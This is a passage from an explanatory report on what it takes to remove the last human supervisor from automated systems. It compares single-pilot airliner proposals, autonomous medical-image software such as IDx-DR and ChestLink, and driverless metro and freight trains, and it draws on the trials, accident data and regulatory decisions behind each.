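The conditions probably exaggerated the effect. Participants arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep and could not have coffee or snacks while flying. But long-haul crews also fly through the night, so the test was partly realistic.

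Designers could easily overlook how the sleeping colleague made matters worse. Pilots moved around less and called the cabin and air traffic control less often because they did not want to wake the other person. They also hesitated to end the rest period, even after they realised the airport closure required it. One pilot became less sleepy once the colleague returned, partly because there was someone to talk to. An awake co-pilot therefore helps keep the first pilot alert, in addition to catching errors.

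### When a pilot falls ill

Estimates of how often pilots become completely incapacitated vary widely. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite 0.45 cases per ten million flight hours, while Zon and Roelen give about one in a million, apparently per flight hour, for pilots aged 55 to 65. Even the lower estimate is 45 times the usual limit for a catastrophic equipment failure, so no regulator could accept one pilot as the only safeguard on a large airliner.

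In American records from the 1980s, 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. By the rule of three, that puts the second pilot's failure rate below about 6%. Another 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of a second pilot, because accident records probably leave out lone pilots who recovered in time to land.

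Partial incapacitation is much more common. The 4,161 pilots who answered the study's survey questions on the subject reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours on average, or on about one ten-hour flight in 50. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary exhaustion. But they leave out cases that no colleague noticed, and a pilot flying alone would have nobody in the cockpit to notice the problem.

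In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect it. Zon and Roelen want any replacement for that pilot to detect it about as well, but they found no instrument that could. Cameras can track eyelids, but may be unreliable in poor light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but would discover a collapse 7.5 minutes late on average and might miss subtle signs. Cargo flights also have no flight attendants.

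A delay of a few minutes is much less dangerous during cruise, when the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady, than just before landing. Using a single pilot only during cruise is therefore a considerably easier problem than using one for the whole flight.

### Who catches the pilot's mistakes

When the sick passenger in the A350 experiment needed a hospital, each crew had to choose an airport. Lisbon, the obvious choice, had just closed because of the weather. One pilot flying alone did not notice the closure and chose Lisbon. The crew corrected the mistake after the captain came back and they went through the options together. In another crew, the returning captain first chose Lisbon, and the crew eventually settled on Rabat.

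Pilots call this cross-checking. It differs from the supervision in earlier examples because the second pilot checks a human as well as a machine. As an invented example, suppose a pilot makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million flight hours and a colleague misses one in 20. Five mistakes then go uncaught, compared with all 100 if the colleague is asleep.

To reduce that number, the manufacturer would have to build a machine that catches 95 in 100 human mistakes, including bad decisions. A better autopilot would not help, because the pilot makes the mistakes. Zon and Roelen think software could check some predictable tasks, but not all of them. Pilots can also check their own work, but a pilot who has overlooked an airport closure may well overlook it again.

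Cost can therefore rise sharply before the last human is removed. Two pilots supervise each other, so removing one leaves the other unsupervised. Scales of automation levels do not show this change because they rank what the machine does and do not count the people watching it.

### Why one pilot needs an aircraft that can fly with none

The increase in automation is larger if the second pilot is not aboard at all. A lone pilot could collapse at any moment, including during take-off, so in practice the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that it would have to detect the collapse almost instantly, then abandon or complete the take-off, choose a suitable airport, fly there and land.

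Some small aircraft already have part of this equipment, such as an emergency system that lands the aircraft if the pilot cannot. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, which put fewer people at risk. Large airliners can land automatically on suitable runways, though a crew still sets up the approach.

Once an aircraft can do all this, the remaining pilot mostly monitors it and makes decisions when something unforeseen happens. People get bored and lose practice in that kind of job. By then, the manufacturer would also have done much of the work needed to remove the last pilot.

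The alternatives also have drawbacks. A flight attendant trained as a back-up pilot would need regular practice and would have to be on every flight. A pilot on the ground could help, but would need a secure and reliable link to the aircraft. One ground pilot per flight would save nothing, while one who watched several flights might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

### What the study concluded

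EASA announced that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It qualified this by noting that the researchers took the current cockpit design as their reference and that the conclusion holds "within the limits of the research".

Manufacturers intend to fly the solo cruise in cockpits with new equipment, but they had not given the researchers details of that equipment. Zon and Roelen repeatedly note that they could not estimate how well it would work, so their findings do not show that the solo cruise is unsafe. The manufacturers may have had good commercial reasons for secrecy, or the designs may have been unfinished, but the burden of proof was on them.

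The two sides largely agree on what the equipment must do, but they disagree on whether anyone can yet build a cockpit that does it. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, the design aims Airbus set out in 2022 included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload and mistakes, helping the pilot deal with failures, and allowing a safe toilet break. EASA's main concerns were incapacitation, drowsiness, grogginess after waking, cross-checking and toilet breaks.

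EASA wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" before it reconsiders either concept. This would have:

- new functions that reduce the pilot's workload
- monitoring of the crew's performance and alertness, and detection of incapacitation
- a way to prevent security threats.

The equipment must first be shown to help on normal flights with two pilots. If an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot on such a flight, it does little harm because another pilot is sitting beside them, and each miss gives the manufacturer useful data. British airlines used automatic landing in clear weather for the same reason.

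Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA had already called for cockpit changes in its January 2025 safety plan. The agency's 2025 programme focuses on using the new technology with two pilots. In June 2026, EASA still listed a task to write rules for the solo cruise, so it had not formally abandoned the idea.

EASA's separate rules for AI in aviation were further along. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published a first proposal in November 2025 and was still preparing its responses to public comments in September 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, so it would not by itself allow an airline to remove a pilot.

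### Manufacturers and unions

Airbus, Dassault and Embraer joined the study's advisory group, alongside organisations representing airlines and pilots. According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), the subject became so sensitive that EASA kept the researchers away from public conferences and asked them not to open a LinkedIn account.

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that better systems, procedures and training can make up for the resting pilot's absence. Some airlines support the manufacturers, who would profit from selling aircraft that are cheaper to operate.

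Pilots' unions want at least two pilots in the cockpit throughout every passenger flight. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined their campaign. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Sara Nelson, an American flight attendants' leader, who calls the proposal "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Jason Ambrosi, president of the American pilots' union ALPA, argues that two pilots check each other, share the workload and can take over from each other.

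The unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, but the study strongly supports Ambrosi on checking and taking over. The evidence on workload is more mixed. Pilots who handled the sick passenger alone typically rated the mental demand at only three out of ten, though a complex failure could make the workload high. Nelson's claim that "one pilot means no backup" fits a single-pilot flight better than a solo cruise, where the second pilot is asleep but can return to the cockpit within minutes.

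The pilots in the survey and experiments shared the unions' interest, which may have biased their ratings of fatigue and boredom but is much less likely to explain why one of them chose a closed airport.

### The end of an American exemption

For more than 40 years, American regulators had allowed one pilot to fly certain two-pilot business jets, the older, heavier models in Cessna's Citation 500 series. The exemption let owners fly alone after special training, without adding new automation to the aircraft.

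On 28 September 2026, the US regulator, the FAA, announced that it would end these exemptions. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) explains that when it granted the first one in 1984, no data showed that flying smaller Citations with one pilot was less safe than flying the larger ones with two. The FAA also expected the exemption to produce useful data. It thus accepted a lack of evidence of harm, while EASA would later ask for evidence that flying with one pilot was safe.

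The training did not remain a reliable substitute. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in unapproved devices and falsified tests. For one category of training provider, the FAA withdrew or refused to extend 13 of 14 exemptions. The providers also had no ongoing contact with the pilots they had trained, and those pilots might not know when an exemption had ended.

The FAA also found that, with one pilot, the larger Citations had about twice the accident rate of the smaller ones. Both groups had a single pilot, so this comparison cannot show how much a second one would have helped. It suggests that designing a cockpit for one person matters, which fits EASA's position. But the FAA calculated the rate per aircraft instead of per hour flown, and the poor training could also explain some of the difference.

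The decision affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, 2026), whose owners now face the cost of a second pilot. Their association and a business aviation group asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026), then requested a 90-day pause (Ryan, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*, 2026).

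FAA head Bryan Bedford conceded that the move had seemed abrupt but defended it as the result of years of data, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency might consider allowing single-pilot flying again for owners who accept additional training and modify their aircraft.

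## Medical images read without a doctor

Diabetic eye disease usually takes years to cause blindness, whereas a pilot's mistake can kill within minutes. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a program called IDx-DR to look for this disease in photographs of the eye without a doctor checking the result. The FDA granted this authorisation, the first of its kind in any field of medicine, even though the program had missed about one in eight patients with the disease in its main trial.

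### Advice and final answers

Most software for medical images advises a doctor. According to Vara, a company that makes breast-screening software, early programs marked areas for the radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) to inspect, and newer ones also rate how suspicious each area is. The radiologist still reads the whole image and can overrule the software, so a disease goes unreported only if both miss it. An autonomous program reports the case in the radiologist's place, and no one checks the image for disease the program missed.

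Developers have made such programs acceptable by limiting what they do. IDx-DR checks every patient for a single condition. ChestLink, a program for chest X-rays, reports only the images it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists.

### The trial of IDx-DR

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten American primary care practices. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the results were final.

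Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The program prompted them to retake poor pictures, then gave one of two results. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) describes these as a referral to an eye specialist or advice to be screened again in 12 months. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three trained readers graded them by majority vote. Both methods gave usable results for 819 patients.

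Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. The researchers had agreed on the targets with the FDA beforehand.

| | Level the trial had to rule out | Preset target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

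The program found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. That rules out a true sensitivity of 75%, but not one slightly below the 85% target. To rule that out at the same detection rate, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease.

The expert grading was incomplete for 40 patients. When the researchers assumed that the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which still passed. The program could not get good enough pictures for another 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. A clinic therefore also has to refer patients who get no result.

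An almost identical version of the program had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the drop to less skilled photographers and to expert pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina. A regulator who had relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the program to miss one case in 33, but it missed one in eight.

### Why missing one patient in eight was acceptable

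Specialists' detection rates were fairly easy to match. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations, so for many patients the program did not replace an examination.

The question was also narrow. The FDA authorised the program only for adults aged 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the trial used one model of camera. *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* put this type of device in Class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another trial, at eight practices, which the maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina.

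Most of the patients the program missed still had time for a later examination to catch the disease. The program detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease. When the experts also used scans that measure the thickness of the retina, it detected 47 of 51. If the program missed 13% of cases each year and the misses were independent, it would miss the same patient two years running less than 2% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because whatever made the disease hard to detect once may do so again, or lower, because the disease becomes easier to see as it progresses. Later screening helps only if the patient comes back, and many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations.

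Referral is a low-risk fallback because a specialist examines patients with a positive result before starting treatment. The program wrongly referred 65 of the 621 patients without the disease, but each needed only an extra appointment. Its designers could therefore accept many false alarms, while Uber's engineers could not, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is dangerous.

Only the negative results are not checked by a doctor. The trial had 581 of them, and 25 were wrong, or about one in 23. That error rate would be far too high for automatic landings, but here an error usually delays treatment by about a year.

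A specialist would also look for other diseases. The program did not flag six patients with a sign of possible glaucoma, or 13 with signs that can precede macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. The program was not designed to find either disease, so these cases don't count against its sensitivity, but a patient could easily take "rescreen in 12 months" to mean their eyes are healthy.

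### ChestLink reports only what looks clearly normal

A chest X-ray can show dozens of diseases, so a developer can't narrow the question as IDx did. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, instead limited which images its program reports on its own. The program, ChestLink, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial program that the radiology news site AuntMinnie identifies as ChestLink. They used consecutive X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Copenhagen-area hospitals, all from January 2020. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), two chest radiologists classified each image without seeing the program's answer, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares the program with the reports hospital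 radiologists wrote at the time.

| | ChestLink | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images detected | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critically abnormal images detected | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |

The comparison probably makes the program look better than it is, because a radiologist may leave out a harmless finding unrelated to why the patient came in. The gap is much smaller for critical findings, which radiologists have strong reasons to report.

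ChestLink achieved this sensitivity by sending nearly every image to a radiologist. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, which is 28% of them and only 7.8% of all the images in the study. A program that sent every image to a radiologist would have a sensitivity of 100% and save no work, so it also matters how often ChestLink was wrong when it called an image normal. It called 130 images normal, and ten of those had some abnormality, one of them critical.

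The critical miss was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, which the original report also missed and a CT scan later revealed. RSNA shows four of the nine minor misses, such as an extra rib and slight wear in the spine, and the original reports also listed all four as normal. Judging by those reports, a supervising radiologist would have corrected none of these five errors. Five errors are too few for a reliable miss rate, but they suggest that a radiologist adds little on the images that are easiest for ChestLink.

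The study's weakest result is the amount of work saved. A radiologist would still have to read 92 of every 100 chest X-rays, and the other eight would probably have been among the quickest. The share removed was higher for outpatients, at 11.6%. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* estimates that AI could clear half of normal images, or about 15% of the total, and cites earlier estimates of 8 to 17%. Oxipit, which sells the software, says it reports up to 80% of healthy X-rays at one customer's clinic.

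### Three thousand patients without a miss

Suppose a regulator wanted proof that a program misses fewer than one in 1,000 patients with a disease. By the rule of three, the developer would have to test it on about 3,000 patients who have the disease without it missing any. Healthy patients do not count towards the 3,000, so the size of the study depends on how common the disease is among the people tested.

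| Condition | Share of people tested who have it | People tested to reach 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Critical abnormality on a chest X-ray (Danish hospitals) | 40% | 7,400 |
| More than mild diabetic eye disease (IDx-DR trial) | 24% | 12,400 |
| Breast cancer at routine screening | 0.5% | 600,000 |

A single miss would raise the breast cancer requirement to about 950,000 screenings. The developer also has to find out which women had cancer. If the software clears a woman and no doctor looks at her images, her cancer may be found only when she notices a lump, so the study has to follow the women who were cleared too.

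Researchers can reduce the number of patients a trial needs by recruiting people who are more likely to be ill. Midway through the IDx-DR trial, the researchers began recruiting patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Of the 319 patients recruited this way, 32% had the eye disease, compared with 19% of the other 500. But a program may do better or worse on such patients than on ordinary ones, so the researchers had to adjust the specificity for the change in recruitment.

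Archives save more time because developers can run a program on years of old images for which the patients' later diagnoses are already known. This works because a stored mammogram doesn't change when a new program reads it, whereas a recorded drive gives little evidence of what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a program this way on Norwegian data. At five cancers per 1,000 screenings, an archive of that size would contain about 5,000 cancers, more than enough for the rule of three. The archive would not show how well the program works on images from next year's X-ray machines, or whether clinics act on its results.

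### What the Swedish trial tested

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and they catch some of each other's mistakes. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either the usual two readers or screening with AI. According to the cancer news site ecancer, the software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, with suspicious areas marked, so every mammogram still had at least one human reader.

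Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women to count interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse.

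The trial is good evidence for using one radiologist instead of two, but it can't show how many cancers the software would miss on its own. It does show how strict a limit of one miss in 1,000 would be. If we count interval cancers as misses, two radiologists without AI missed about 26% of cancers, and the AI group's readers missed about 20%. Some of those cancers were probably invisible or not yet present at screening.

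A developer who had to match that system would need a much smaller study. If the software alone missed 20% of cancers, a study with about 310 cancers would have an 80% chance of showing that it misses fewer than 26%. That takes 62,000 screenings, about a tenth of the 600,000. Much of the cost of removing the last radiologist therefore depends on whether the regulator requires the software to match people or to miss almost no cancers.

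A Spanish trial, published in March 2026, went further than MASAI by leaving out the radiologist for low-risk images. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Their workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. The trial also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which exceeded its preset limit. The extra cancers must have been found in the images that radiologists still read, since no cancer is detected in an image that is cleared. Only a count of interval cancers can show how many cancers were in the images nobody read.

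### Approval, monitoring and liability in 2026

In September 2026, Vara received the first European certificate for software that clears mammograms with no radiologist reading them. The certificate covers only images that the software classifies as clearly normal, and only in organised screening. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main evidence came from a study of a different use, in which radiologists read the mammograms of 463,094 German women and chose when to use AI support.

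Vara credits the certificate largely to its monitoring system, which tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection and recalls at each site, and has radiologists read every image there again if the figures go outside set limits. This should catch a faulty scanner quickly, but missed cancers are harder to spot. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 120 cancers. If the software started to miss one cancer in ten, the site would find 24 fewer over two years, but chance alone typically moves the total for that period by about 15. The monitoring could easily take more than two years to raise an alarm.

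Removing the radiologist also removes the usual way of finding mistakes, comparing one reader with another. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest that radiologists reread a random sample of cleared images. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrongly cleared, they would have to reread 3,000 without finding an error. They would also need to read more carefully than usual, because the original reports in the Danish study missed 6.5% of critical findings.

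Nash and colleagues explain that British rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, so a hospital cannot yet use ChestLink on its own, even though the program has a European certificate. Patients may also have a right under data protection law to refuse a fully automated diagnosis. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in medical devices, but The Next Web reports that this requirement now applies only from August 2028.

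Who is liable for a mistake depends on the product. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The instructions for most radiology software make the doctor responsible for the decision, which makes little sense when no doctor sees the image. Nash and colleagues found no settled rule on whether the manufacturer or the hospital should pay for an autonomous program's mistake.

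Eye screening is the furthest along in use. The maker of IDx-DR, which now sells the program as LumineticsCore, says more than 1,000 clinics have it. Competitors have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another autonomous system in over 1,200 patients. ChestLink has been adopted more slowly. A Norwegian health trust announced a pilot in 2025, three years after certification. AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit* reports that the imaging company Sectra agreed in 2026 to buy Oxipit, ChestLink's maker. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt its autonomous mode immediately, because national guidelines have to permit it first.

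### The harm done by waiting

A regulator who asks for more evidence also delays a program that could be finding disease. This argument is strongest for diabetic eye disease, from which more than 24,000 Americans lose some of their sight every year. If 1,000 people had the disease without knowing it, and half of them saw a specialist who detects 73% of cases, 365 would find out. If software with IDx-DR's sensitivity screened all 1,000 during a visit to their usual doctor, about 870 would find out. Software that detected only 40% of cases would still find more than the specialists if it reached everyone.

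The assumption of full attendance is optimistic but not absurd. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

The software is safe partly because it refers patients to specialists, and the places that need it most have the fewest specialists. In the IDx-DR trial, a specialist would have had to see 238 patients instead of 819, which would free up many scarce appointments. But where no specialist is available, a patient who tests positive can't be referred to one, so an early diagnosis does little good.

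The argument is weaker for chest X-rays. Nash and colleagues report that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Clearing 7.8% of chest X-rays automatically would help but would not close that gap. Radiologists would also have a harder mix of images to read and less practice at recognising normal ones.

Until autonomous software is introduced, women in European breast screening still have their mammograms read, usually by two radiologists. Programmes can also save a lot of work without removing the last reader. MASAI cut the number of readings by 44% while a radiologist still looked at every image. The Spanish trial cut the workload by 64% but recalled more women. The trials took place in different countries and measured workload differently, so the difference between their results is only a rough guide to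 how much work removing the last reader would save.

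## Driverless trains: changing the surroundings instead of the machine

Railways have simplified the surroundings in which their trains run, whereas makers of medical software narrowed the question that their programs answer. Some metros have run without staff on board since the early 1980s, more than 30 years before Waymo's first tests with an empty driver's seat. Their control systems did not need to predict what a pedestrian would do, because the builders kept pedestrians off the track.

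### The four grades of automation

Railways rank automation in four grades, plus a grade 0 for trams that a person drives entirely by sight. The table condenses the version in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), published by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road.

| Grade | Who accelerates and brakes | Who watches for obstacles | Who handles the doors | Who handles emergencies |
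|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Non-automated | Driver | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 2 Semi-automated | System | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 3 Driverless | System | System | Staff or system | Staff |
| 4 Unattended | System | System | System | System, control-room staff or both |

Even at grade 1, the signalling system sets each train's route and keeps trains apart, so designers of driverless trains start with much of the problem of avoiding other vehicles already solved.

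Grade 2 counts as supervised because the train drives itself while a person watches the track. Grade 3 removes that person, but an attendant on board can still deal with a fire or lead passengers out. Grade 4 removes the attendant too. The train must then confirm that every door is closed and clear before it leaves, detect its own derailment, and give passengers a way to talk to the control room. The operator also needs an evacuation plan for every part of the line.

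Drivers also notice problems that aren't among their listed duties, such as damaged track. The Office of Rail and Road wants operators to replace this work as well, sometimes with a simple procedure. For example, if unattended trains have not run for more than 24 hours, another train must travel the whole line to check that the line is clear.

### Converting Line 1 of the Paris Metro

Paris Metro Line 1 opened in 1900 and carried about 750,000 passengers a day by the time its operator, RATP, converted it. Its trains had controlled their own speed since 1972, with a driver in the cab, so the conversion went straight from grade 2 to grade 4. RATP had opened Line 14 in 1998, but had designed that line to run unattended. Churchill, who directed the Line 1 project, writes in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (2012) that no network had ever converted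 an existing line without interrupting traffic.

RATP's board approved the conversion in April 2004. Heavy work began in 2007, the first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011, and the last drivers left in December 2012. The process took more than eight years, in large part because crews could work on the track for only about three hours a night.

The most visible change was a wall of doors along every platform, which open only when a train is behind them. Engineers had to strengthen the century-old platforms to support the doors, and each station closed for a weekend while the concrete dried. The doors stop people from falling or jumping onto the track, so the train does not have to recognise them there. The doors also had a commercial benefit. Churchill attributes 72% of the line's delays to people on the track, obstructed train doors and similar incidents.

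Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, puts the total cost at €600 million:

- €400 million for new trains
- €150 million for automation and telecommunications
- about €50 million for the platform doors.

The total overstates the price of removing the drivers, because the signalling needed replacing anyway and RATP moved Line 1's fairly new trains to Line 4, where they replaced older ones. The platform doors, however, directly replaced the driver's watch over the platform edge. There were 954 of them, according to ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today*, which works out to roughly €52,000 each. The doors spared RATP from building a machine that could tell a passenger leaning over the edge from one about to fall, and from proving that it almost never got this wrong.

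The doors created a new hazard, because on curved platforms a person could get stuck between the closed platform doors and the train. A driver would have looked for this. RATP fitted bars that a trapped person can push to unlock the doors, and added laser sensors at Bastille, where some of the gaps were very large.

### How much RATP still had to prove

Even with the track closed off, engineers still had to show that the system was safe. Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues (2012) report in *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line* that the new system had to be better than a driver at every safety task, so the team first analysed all of those tasks. It resolved more than 165 risks and used formal methods to show that the safety software was correct. Listing the risks is feasible for a tunnel with doors along its platforms, but a robotaxi developer could never be confident that such a list was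 complete.

Line 1's final trial run without passengers lasted the equivalent of one day, compared with six months on Line 14, according to *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012), a set of slides from the regional transport authority, Île-de-France Mobilités. The engineers had also tested the trains on a separate track and on Line 1 at night, but this was far too little testing to measure a low accident rate. By the end of January 2012, the driverless trains had made 6,300 trips with passengers. Even if none ended in a serious accident, by the rule of three, that would only rule out a serious-accident rate above one in 2,100 trips.

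RATP could accept so little testing partly because it based the design on Line 14, which had been running for 13 years by then. The platform doors also helped by making the old line much more like Line 14. A robotaxi company entering a new city cannot rebuild the streets to match those where its cars have already driven.

For 13 months, trains with and without drivers shared Line 1. Mixing them caused trouble even though one company controlled them all. Drivers had to walk across the tracks at the ends of the line to reach their trains, so RATP divided those areas into zones where walking was allowed and zones where it was not.

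An operator that changes the surroundings has to repeat the work on the next line. RATP decided in 2013 to convert Line 4 and ended manual driving there in December 2023. According to Railway Gazette, the conversion cost €480 million for 14 km, which is about as much per kilometre as Line 1, although the two budgets may not cover the same things. RATP's chief executive called the second conversion more challenging than the first. Waymo, which changed the machine instead, entered its later cities much faster than its first.

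### Stopping as a fallback

When Line 1's control system encounters a situation its rules do not cover, it applies the emergency brakes. If control room staff are in doubt, they cut power to the line, which also stops the trains. Both rules appear in *Comité ligne 1* (2012), an Île-de-France Mobilités presentation on the first months of driverless running.

In the harm-rate model, stopping the train replaces much of what the supervisor does, because a fault that the system has detected then leads only to a delay. The early faults on Line 1 included trains that stopped communicating and trains whose position the system had lost. In the first month of mixed running, only 79% of scheduled peak-hour trains ran, compared with about 92% over 2011 as a whole. Engineers could correct the software while the line was in use, because most of its remaining faults delayed passengers instead of endangering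 them.

A train can stop safely largely because the signals keep the next train away. A car that stops on a motorway depends on the drivers behind it noticing. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its equipment has to keep working after a failure, and the Trident needed three autopilot channels for this reason. A train's designer can often choose a simpler system that detects its own failure and brakes.

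A stopped train can still be dangerous, perhaps most of all when it is on fire in a tunnel. If a passenger raises an alarm between stations, the Office of Rail and Road wants the controllers to send the train on to a suitable stopping point, where help can reach it. Passengers who lose patience may force the doors and climb down onto the track, so opening a door must stop the train, alert the controllers and cut the power.

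On 22 January 2016, a software fault stopped every train on Line 1, showing both the benefit and the drawback of this fallback. Staff had to evacuate sixteen trains stuck in the tunnel, and service did not resume until the next morning.

Unattended trains therefore still need people nearby. During the conversion, RATP placed teams every four or five stations to reach trains in trouble. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some metros put attendants on trains that can run without them.

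### AutoHaul: 1,700 kilometres without a wall

The mining company Rio Tinto runs iron-ore trains about 2.4 km long between its mines and ports in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Its driverless system, AutoHaul, covers a network of about 1,700 km. Walling off the whole network would have been extremely expensive, and public roads cross the track.

Trials on the network began in early 2007. Railway Gazette's *Rio Tinto to go driverless* reports that Rio Tinto approved the project after 126 trips on a section of main line. The table shows how the plan changed, with figures from that article, from *Rio Tinto invests US$518 million in autonomous trains* and from iTnews' *Rio Tinto's robot train budget soars above $1bn*.

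| Date of plan | Budget | Expected driverless running |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | US$371 million | On most of the network within five years |
| 2012 | US$518 million | First train in 2014, completion in 2015 |
| Early 2018 | US$940 million | Completion in 2018 |

Not all of the delay was technical. The railway journalist Sneider reports that Rio Tinto shelved the first plan during the recession of 2008 and 2009. The second plan still finished three years late and 81% over budget. Fourtune and colleagues expected Line 1 to exceed its budget by about 5%.

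From early 2017, the trains drove themselves with a driver on board. That October, a train ran almost 100 km without one for the first time. Australia's rail safety regulator accredited the system in May 2018, and *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System* (Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues) dates the first driverless delivery of ore to 10 July. By then, according to Mining Journal, the trains had covered more than 3 million km in autonomous mode, less than a tenth of the distance Waymo's cars had driven before the public could ride without a safety driver. Rio Tinto (2019) announced full deployment on 28 December 2018, nearly 12 years after the first trials.

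The main danger to the public is at level crossings, where a road crosses the track. Hughes (2022), in *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*, counts 47 crossings with active warning systems on the driverless part of the network. At its top speed of 75 km/h, a loaded train covers 700 metres in 34 seconds. It needs more than that distance to stop, so a driver who first sees a stranded truck 500 metres ahead will hit it. Hughes, an engineer at Rio Tinto, notes that drivers who tried to intervene were "rarely successful". This made the human supervisor comparatively easy to replace for this hazard.

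Rio Tinto replaced the driver's lookout at active crossings with laser scanners beside the track. They monitor each crossing and can stop a train that is still far away. In one case, a truck stayed on a crossing too long and the train stopped about 55 metres short of it. The scanners have had trouble with dust, wildlife, low sun and the crossing's own barriers, which reflect the laser light. Neither the scanners nor a driver could prevent a collision when a vehicle drives onto the crossing just as the train arrives.

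The driver's less obvious work, such as noticing a collision, also had to be replaced. A 28,000-tonne train could hit a car in a remote area without derailing, and Hughes asks how anyone would know. The locomotives therefore carry collision detectors, which stop the train after an impact. They originally had no equipment to recognise obstacles ahead. Railway Age's *Supply Side* (2022) describes a three-month trial of such equipment, held more than three years after full deployment. Rio Tinto could run trains without it because few people live near the line and the trains carry no passengers.

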